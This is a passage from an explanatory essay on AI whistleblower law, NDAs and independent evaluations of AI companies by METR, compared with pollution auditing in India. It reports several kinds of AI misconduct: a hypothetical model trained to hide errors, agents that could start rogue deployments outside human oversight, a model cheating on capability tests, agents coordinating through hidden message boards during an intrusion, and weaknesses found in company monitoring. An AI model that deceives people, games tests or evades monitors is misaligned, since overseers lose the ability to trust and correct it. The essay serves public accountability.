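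But subdivision (g) of the section excludes trade-secret information. The engineer could therefore be immune from a trade-secret lawsuit for telling an official about the grader, yet lose her California protection against being fired for it.

If no statute protects her, she can argue that enforcing the contract would be against public policy. American courts generally weigh the interest in enforcing promises against the harm that enforcement would do to the public, and release someone only if the harm clearly matters more. The amount of material she took will also matter. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, refused to excuse an employee of a General Dynamics company who had copied about 11 gigabytes of files to support a fraud claim, because she had not shown why she needed so much.

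A related doctrine lets people sue an employer that fires them for a reason contrary to public policy, and the Harvard law student Ben Gantt thinks an employee who disclosed a serious AI risk might win such a case. But LawAI warns that even with a lawyer's help, it is often difficult to predict whether judge-made protections will apply. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) also points out that an NDA can silence people even when a court would refuse to enforce it, because the threat of a lawsuit may be enough.

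### Dangers that break no law

Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical company whose tests show that its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, and publicly misrepresents the test results. An employee reports this in confidence to a government agency, and the company fires her. Bullock and Arnold doubted that she would have any legal remedy, because it was unclear whether the company had broken a law. California has since given some safety staff protection for reporting catastrophic risks, but most older rules still apply only to reports of a suspected violation.

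These protections also depend on who receives the information. Even if the company had clearly committed a crime, neither the trade-secret immunity nor section 1102.5 would protect an employee who gave the evidence to a newspaper or an independent evaluator.

There are good reasons to limit who can receive a disclosure. LawAI notes that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could get a rival's model weights and methods by hiring one of the rival's employees. This concern and the risk of misuse are strong reasons to stop the engineer from publishing the details of Ostler's grader, but weak reasons to stop her from describing a danger that breaks no law to an official who will keep it confidential.

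### An NDA and the tobacco industry

Jeffrey Wigand, the former head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, began to talk about cigarettes when they were a legal product. The company had fired him in 1993. Later that year it sued him, alleging that he had broken his confidentiality agreement by discussing his severance terms, and suspended his family's health benefits. Wigand, whose daughter had a serious medical condition, signed a stricter, lifelong agreement.

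In 1995 he nevertheless gave an interview to the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. CBS had never signed his NDA, but its lawyers feared that Brown & Williamson would sue the network for inducing him to break it, a claim known as tortious interference, so CBS at first broadcast the story without the interview. An evaluator that asked Ostler's staff for secrets would run a similar risk.

Wigand's account became public through Mississippi's lawsuit against the tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating smokers. He testified for the state in November 1995, although a Kentucky court had ordered him to keep quiet. He said that the company's chief executive had privately acknowledged that nicotine was addictive, which the executive later denied to Congress under oath. The Wall Street Journal published the testimony in January 1996, and CBS broadcast the interview the next month. Brown & Williamson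 dropped its lawsuit against him in 1997 as part of a wider settlement, so no court made a final ruling on whether the agreement bound him.

The danger alone might not have been enough to get Wigand heard. He also had evidence that an executive had lied to Congress, and a state attorney general wanted his testimony. An AI employee with a purely technical worry may have neither advantage.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

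In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. She wrote that even admitting the agreement existed would breach it (quoted by Simon Willison). Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign. In his account, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, the paperwork gave him 60 days before he lost his equity, and he and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity's value at nearly $2 million. Few people would risk that much for a complaint they didn't believe, so his refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that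 he was right about the risks.

Altman said he had not known about the threat to cancel equity. According to Business Insider, Vox then published documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company wide powers over employees' equity. OpenAI had already begun to back down, and it told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. It also released most of them from the non-disparagement clause. Quartz noted that it did not release those with mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to disparage them.

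On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) reprints it in full. The signatories asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to block criticism about risk, and to tolerate such criticism in public as long as trade secrets stayed protected. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies not to punish people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

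Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected strongly to that last request. He thought it would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged fit, which could be dangerous, and would damage the trust that had allowed them to discuss AI risk openly. He overstated the request, since the letter's signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate internal process once one existed. But his worry was reasonable, because they did not specify who would decide whether a process was adequate.

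Others complained that the signatories had revealed almost nothing. The newsletter Platformer, in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, found only one specific allegation in the accompanying press coverage. According to Kokotajlo, some staff thought that Microsoft had added an updated GPT-4 to Bing before it had been properly tested. Microsoft at first denied this but later largely confirmed it, admitting, according to a letter to Altman from two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), that it had used an early version in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it.

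Outsiders can learn little from the vagueness of the rest, because people under an NDA have to be vague whether their secrets are alarming or trivial. Some signatories may have had no secrets to reveal. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that he had nothing to warn about but had signed because he thought employees should have the right to warn. William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, was more specific when he testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. He said that for long periods, security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. The public had only his word for this, but a reviewer with access to OpenAI's security records could have investigated the claim.

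ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the SEC. They alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that employees had to give up whistleblower awards. If the agreements did contain these terms, they resembled the ones for which the SEC had fined D.E. Shaw and Monolith. Senator Chuck Grassley gave OpenAI two weeks to say how many employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities and whether it had agreed (Grassley, 2024).

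### What changed afterwards

By the end of July 2024, OpenAI had told senators that it had voided the non-disparagement clauses of all current and former employees. According to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. Under the current version, *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff may report concerns to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company, which promises not to retaliate.

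The policy still classes unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including the press, as misconduct. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* that, in autumn 2026, OpenAI parted with three staff who had allegedly shared sensitive details with an outside testing group. AIWI considers the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier developer, but thinks it unclear whether employees could enforce in court any promises that go beyond their existing legal rights.

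In November 2026, Google DeepMind employees protested against a lifelong ban on criticism that was still in their contracts. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that Google had removed the ban for new hires and said it did not apply it to former employees, but the researchers wanted the company to change the old contracts too. They were right to press for this, because a company can later decide to enforce a clause, and a cautious person may obey it even if the company never enforces it.

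### What the Ostler engineer may say

Suppose the engineer works in California, has signed an ordinary NDA and still has her job. She can speak most freely to her own lawyer, who must keep what she says confidential. Ostler's lawyers represent the company, not her. The federal immunity lets her tell her lawyer even about the grader, if her purpose is to report a suspected violation of law. If she only wants to know what her contract allows, she should leave the grader out, because the lawyer can answer without it.

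What she can tell a regulator depends on what Ostler has told other people. If Ostler assured a customer that all the customer's records were safe when Ostler's own transcripts showed that the model had lost some, she might reasonably suspect a breach of consumer-protection law. She could then report it to California's attorney general, and section 1102.5 would protect her job. She would be safer describing the hidden errors and leaving out the grader, because of the exclusion for trade secrets. If Ostler has deceived nobody but plans to release a model that hides its mistakes, she may have no violation to report. A court might still find her NDA unenforceable on grounds of public policy, but she would be taking a risk by relying on that.

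If Ostler has hired METR and told staff to answer its questions, she can answer them within the limits Ostler has set, but she needs permission to go beyond them. If Ostler has no agreement with METR, the law gives her little more freedom to share secrets with METR than with anyone else, because METR is neither a government agency nor her lawyer. She could argue that she was reaching an official "indirectly" through METR, but it would be rash to rely on that argument.

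She can give a reporter her opinion of Ostler, provided she has signed no non-disparagement clause, and she can explain in general terms how training might teach a model to hide errors. Ostler could still fire her for speaking, since most American employees can lose their jobs for any reason the law does not forbid. She cannot disclose the transcripts, the error rate or the grader. She has somewhat more freedom to discuss her working conditions, because California Labor Code § 232.5 protects such disclosures as long as she reveals no proprietary information. She could probably tell the reporter that the safety team is badly overworked, but not what it has found.

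## Outside evaluators as trusted intermediaries

Ostler can lawfully show METR the transcripts, though its engineer cannot do so on her own. Ostler would then be using METR as a trusted intermediary, as several real developers did in 2026. The terms varied between reviews, and METR usually published them, so outsiders can see how much control each company kept.

### How a review runs

Before the reviewer sees any evidence, she and Ostler agree on a contract. It sets the question, the systems and dates she may examine, what she must keep secret, and what Ostler may do to her report. These terms largely determine how far outsiders can trust the result.

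Ostler then gives her access. She might only test the model over the internet and send Ostler a questionnaire, or she might work in Ostler's offices, search its logs and interview its engineers. If she can't tell from the thousand transcripts how common the concealment is, she can ask for the total number of tasks, and Ostler decides whether to hand it over.

In her first report, which is private, she can describe the change to the grader and quote the transcripts at length, and Ostler's engineers can correct her mistakes. Ostler then marks the passages it wants removed. She can accept, object or suggest vaguer wording, such as "a change partway through training" in place of a description of the grader.

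Finally, she publishes what remains, with a redaction statement. If the grader is her reason for expecting Ostler's next model to hide errors too, she should say in the statement that her forecast depends on something readers can't see.

### The spring pilot

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that followed roughly this sequence with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including raw reasoning traces, and told METR how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved the non-public details that METR could disclose, and METR then wrote one public report.

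METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' defences. Companies would not want to publicise this conclusion, which is some evidence that they did not control it.

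None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. Some of METR's earlier contracts had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. This time, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits in response.

But each company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its non-public information. METR wrote the private reports before that point, so a company could apparently have read METR's findings and withdrawn because it disliked them. Readers know that four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth withdrew. METR's website also lists Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted frontier risk assessments. Amazon may have taken part in a different exercise, but outsiders can't check.

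The redaction statement was also limited in scope. METR wrote that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. It flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. The companies also removed some "interesting pieces of color" that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not flag those. Readers therefore know that METR thinks its conclusions hold despite the redactions, but not how much the companies removed.

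METR wrote that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this influenced the silent exit and its fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Leaving out weak claims is ordinary care. Avoiding comparisons is a greater loss to the public, because a regulator or customer would like to know which of the four companies monitors its agents least carefully. But the companies might have refused to take part in anything that looked like a ranking. The same trade-off appears in the economics of coarse grades, where a vaguer certificate gives the public less information but attracts more firms.

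The report came out on 19 May, two months after the period it covered. METR expected agents to become capable of substantially more robust rogue deployments in the coming months, so the reassuring part of its conclusion was already becoming outdated when the public first read it.

### A review that needed the company's approval

In June METR went back to weaker terms to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It signed a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the resulting post. In return, OpenAI provided the finished model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning, and updated answers to the questionnaire from the spring pilot.

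METR tried to measure the model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the result depended on how METR counted the cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. If METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

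METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement, but it still concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of others on software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. That conclusion depended partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Because its own test was inconclusive, METR relied more on the company's figures than it otherwise would have.

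METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check for confidential material and would not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR made no changes to its conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result of the review. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". That warning is justified because, even if OpenAI never intended to use this power, a reviewer who knows the company must approve her text may write a milder first draft, and no later note about changes would reveal that.

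OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved, and in its evaluation METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would catch worse behaviour too. It gave OpenAI's "extensive monitoring" of internal use as one reason. That reassurance looked weaker after METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI risk, spent three weeks testing the monitoring from inside OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found vulnerabilities in the system as it existed on and before 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the ones affecting production, but METR has not verified this.

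METR had warned in June that a pre-release test could not show whether models were learning to evade monitoring, because finding this out requires deep access to a company's internal systems. An outsider who read only the reassuring part of the June post would have overestimated what METR could know.

### Six days at OpenAI

In the Hugging Face investigation, reviewers had access to an incident while OpenAI was still working out what had happened. Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR had planned only the first two days. OpenAI invited the team back, first to answer the team's questions about the data and then to fix gaps the team had pointed out.

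Those gaps concerned the completeness of the transcripts. The team at first had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss agents that misbehaved in other ways. After the team described this limitation in its second private report, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used a shared message board, bringing the total to about 1,300.

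The team then tested how complete the new set was by taking 100 random messages from a separate record of the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity in the period. Many transcripts lacked small pieces, so the team had a little over 90% of the activity. OpenAI supplied both records, so this check would not catch a company determined to falsify everything. It is still much better than a company's assurance that it has handed over everything relevant. A reviewer at Ostler could run a similar check by comparing the safety team's transcripts with customers' complaints about lost records.

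OpenAI also chose the dates the team would investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from the last seven days. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. The team did not see OpenAI's report on the hack before publication and did not check its claims. The team could therefore describe what the agents had done during one week, but could not judge whether OpenAI should have prevented it or whether the company had responded well.

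US Senator Richard Blumenthal objected to these limits in a letter to Sam Altman on 9 September (Blumenthal, 2026). He cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms, allowed data on only one week and limited other access. He added that other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. He asked whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood anything they requested, and whether the two organizations had unrestricted access to the logs for the whole episode.

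METR's account supports much of this criticism. OpenAI did set the dates, and "a single week" describes the transcripts well, though the formal scope was longer. METR also wrote that OpenAI had shared more data on several occasions, and praised the company for being forthcoming, but a company can be forthcoming and still limit which period is investigated. In a footnote, METR reported that several researchers had said the models had tended to set up similar message boards since at least May, which suggests that the period outside OpenAI's chosen dates was worth investigating too.

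OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model behind most of the attack. This is an important loss, because readers need to know about training to judge whether later models will behave the same way. But METR noted the removal where it occurred in the text, so readers at least know that the information exists.

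A redaction statement does not cover all of a company's influence on a report. OpenAI gave feedback beyond its redactions, and METR made corrections and edited "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. METR also wrote that knowing a report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgement calls, though it stood by its substantive claims. Readers can't tell whether the edits made the report clearer or gentler. METR could have reduced this doubt by listing the main changes.

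Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days when many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. They delegated most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. Using another company's model would have removed this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would probably not have let a rival's system read its transcripts. METR thought it could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI help, but because the model was unreliable, readers should trust METR's broad account more than any single anecdote.

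### Employee-like access at Anthropic

According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where a company could redact its report, METR had the right to disclose whether the company had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information. These rights do not let METR publish the information itself, but they prevent a company from passing off a heavily redacted report as complete.

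The next day Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised this in September. He wanted embedded evaluators to verify that companies followed their safety practices, to report incidents and to help assess training as well as finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic hopes that evaluators will come to understand its systems as well as it does, and says they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

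EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes an arrangement in which six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories defined in advance, but it decides what falls within each category. Fixed categories help only if they are narrow, since Anthropic could interpret a phrase like "commercially sensitive" broadly enough to cover most of what happens inside an AI company.

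Access on this scale does not guarantee a good evaluation. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators need expertise suited to the system, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. She also pointed out that someone who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it.

Not every review that autumn had the new terms. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, Anthropic could veto the review and redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. But they had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR had agreed to do it before the October announcement. "METR reviewed Anthropic"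 could describe either this review or a much deeper one, so readers need the note at the top of each report to tell them apart.

OpenAI has also pledged to embed assessors, but it does not appear to have announced a team, terms or a start date. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that in September the company offered a voluntary playbook for reporting incidents, under which third-party auditors would help with more complex cases. This would be useful, but it is not a substitute for embedded evaluators, who might find an incident before the company does. An auditor called in afterward sees only what the company has noticed and decided to treat as complex.

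### The November assessment

Anthropic's arrangement with METR produced its most important result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. The assessment examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny, a METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from 12 August, the equivalent of two and a half people working full time. That is about 27 weeks of work for one person, compared with 18 working days on site at OpenAI. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

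METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it had cut confidential details that might help competitors move faster. METR found some of these details hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide, so it listed what it could and could not discuss.

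The next table compares the main points METR made in public with the categories it saw but could not describe. It draws on Bot Mutiny's summary and on *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

| Subject | What METR could tell the public | What it could not describe |
|---|---|---|
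| Pace of progress | About twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR | Key intermediate measures |
| Causes | Perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, and none to faster growth in training compute | Estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning gains from better methods |
| Obstacles | METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration | Details of the bottlenecks |
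| The future | AI could not yet contribute highly significant work to the core of training by itself, but researchers saw "signs of life" | Details of forecasts |

A reader relying only on the published numbers could reasonably believe that progress has sped up, but should be much less sure that its pace has doubled. Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated in its main calculation that scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, observed that the acceleration appears only when the data include the companies' unreleased models.

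To go further, readers must trust METR's judgement of the hidden evidence. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its real case is stronger than the one it could publish. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another expert with the same access might therefore have reached a different figure. Cotra's argument for publishing evidence applies strongly here because the disagreement is about what the evidence means as well as what it is.

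Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a rival could copy a training method from a good description. It is less obvious how an overall estimate of algorithmic progress would help a rival much, though it might reveal that a line of research was worth pursuing. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. He also supported journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see evidence that a voluntary review cannot make public.

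Despite the gaps, METR told the public things that Anthropic had not. In the public version of its report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with METR's description of the private version. According to that description, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, though the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

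The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its accompanying review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR had also disagreed publicly with Anthropic in May, when it wrote that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not examine whether Anthropic had been right to leave non-public evidence out of that report.

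METR also revealed that Anthropic had narrowed the November assessment partway through by dropping a check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, but that is only slightly reassuring, because Anthropic presumably already had some idea of what the check would show. There may have been an innocent reason for dropping it, such as the difficulty of classifying work that serves both purposes. If Anthropic had been able to drop the check without METR disclosing it, the public would not have known to ask why.

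Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment. The power it announced in October is narrower, covering only predefined categories. The next report will show whether this limit makes a practical difference. If Anthropic again removes most of the important evidence, the categories are probably too wide.

### Money, friends and free credits

A reviewer who depends on a company may be reluctant to criticise it, so METR limits the money it takes. It accepts no payment for evaluations or risk assessments, and says it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Foundations and individuals fund it through donations, and it also receives some support from the UK AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office.

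METR accepts free use of the companies' models. In the Hugging Face investigation alone, METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of credits. OpenAI also raised the team's limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, and the analysis would have taken far longer without the increase. METR gains little from the credits it uses to read a company's own logs, except the ability to do the review. But it also uses free tokens for its other research and engineering. A company could withdraw those after a harsh report, and METR would then have to replace them or do less of that work.

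The harshest criticism comes from a newsletter writer, Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, who answers the question with a flat no. Gyges gives several reasons:

- METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside.
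- It told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.
- Its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which in turn received money from Coefficient Giving. That organisation's main funders have invested in Anthropic.
- Anthropic can expel METR whenever it likes. A bank cannot expel a government examiner, although Anthropic has compared the two.

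Curi reported similar concerns about personal ties. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face hack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left for METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. That timing eases the concern about Christiano, but readers would also want to know when discussions about the board seat began. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and people from frontier developers are well placed to evaluate models.

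METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. In the November assessment, it disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Disclosure lets readers take a conflict into account, but they have little basis for deciding how much weight to give it.

Evaluators' ties could bias them in different directions. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR for links to effective altruism, a movement in which many members have long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Suspected friendship with Anthropic is a reason to doubt METR's reassurances, while a suspected desire to raise the alarm is a reason to doubt its warnings.

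METR's record gives both groups some reason to trust it. It has published findings that its hosts probably did not welcome, and it has also judged several risks to be low. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team did not expect to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, which makes it less likely that they were looking for evidence to support an alarm they had already decided to raise.

Gyges's point about expulsion is harder to answer. METR lists 15 sets of model evaluations since 2023, and it carried out 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. When a model's weights are not public, METR needs the company's cooperation to examine more than the public can. It has said that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. It may therefore be most cautious about the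 complaints that outsiders most need to hear, and a larger staff or stricter rules on donations would not change that. The October dismissals of three OpenAI researchers may also make company staff more guarded in interviews, however independent the evaluator is.

A sceptical reader should give more weight to METR's criticisms of a company than to its reassurances, unless the reader suspects METR of exaggerating danger. The reassurances still deserve considerable weight when METR had broad access, could publish without approval and flagged the important gaps. They deserve much less when METR read only one document or needed the company's permission to publish.

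### The evaluator's own secrets

Companies also have to trust the evaluator. METR has held confidential information from several competing companies at once, so a thief might learn more by breaking into its systems than into any one company's.

METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see what it writes, and everyone refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses, and has outside experts test its security at least once a year. It also holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an auditor has examined the design of its security controls as of a particular date, but not how well they worked over time.

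These precautions have not prevented attacks. METR (2026) disclosed that in March thieves stole a key to its account for public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case. It called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. Working on a company's own equipment, as METR now does at Anthropic, probably reduces this risk, because fewer of the company's secrets need to leave its systems.

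The same precautions can keep the public from learning that a review exists. METR restricts information about which developer it is working with and when, and warns staff that even confirming they don't have access to a model can reveal information. Except in official communications, staff may comment on AI companies using only public information. These rules make sense because METR wants companies to keep sharing secrets with it. But if METR were reviewing Ostler and Ostler wanted to keep the review secret, a reporter who asked METR about it would get no useful answer and would have no reason to find Ostler's silence suspicious.

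## What audits and inspections in other industries show

METR has reviewed AI companies for only a few years. Other industries have let auditors and inspectors see their secrets for much longer, and in a few cases someone later checked whether the auditors or inspectors had told the truth. The most careful of these checks took place at factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

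Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, though the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports, and a firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the area, would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

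With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. They picked about half at random for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges turned up unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
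- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end of the study, the researchers sent engineers to a sample of those plants too, to compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, many of the reports were false. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also reported that 73% of plants were at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while back-checks found 19% in that range. A reading just below the limit presumably attracts less suspicion than a very low one.

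The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Across all pollutants, the study's averages imply that about one in three reports of compliance was false under the old system, and about one in twelve under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. The improvement therefore came from changing the auditors' incentives rather than from recruiting more honest auditors.

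Average pollution at the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. In Duflo and colleagues' explanation, honest reports changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but usually threatened closure or cut off the power when a reading was more than ten times the limit.

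Because the researchers assigned plants at random, the results are strong evidence that the four changes worked in combination, but they can't show which change mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised. The researchers doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since an unmonitored auditor could simply have kept the money. They also warn that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors if the system ran for longer than two years.

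About 30% of the plants filed no audit in a typical year, and there were signs that especially dirty plants were avoiding audits under the old system. Better auditors could not fix this problem, which resembles an AI company quietly withdrawing from a review.

Pollution is also easier to audit than AI. Gujarat had legal limits and a standard way to measure a chimney's emissions. A second reviewer at Ostler could recount how often the model hid an error in a sample of tasks, but nobody could use a recount to check a forecast that the next model will behave the same way.

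### Accountants and credit raters

Companies choose and pay their own financial auditors too. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts in its accounts. It had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing AI companies. Andersen risked losing both fees if it upset Enron, and it sometimes audited work it had helped to design.

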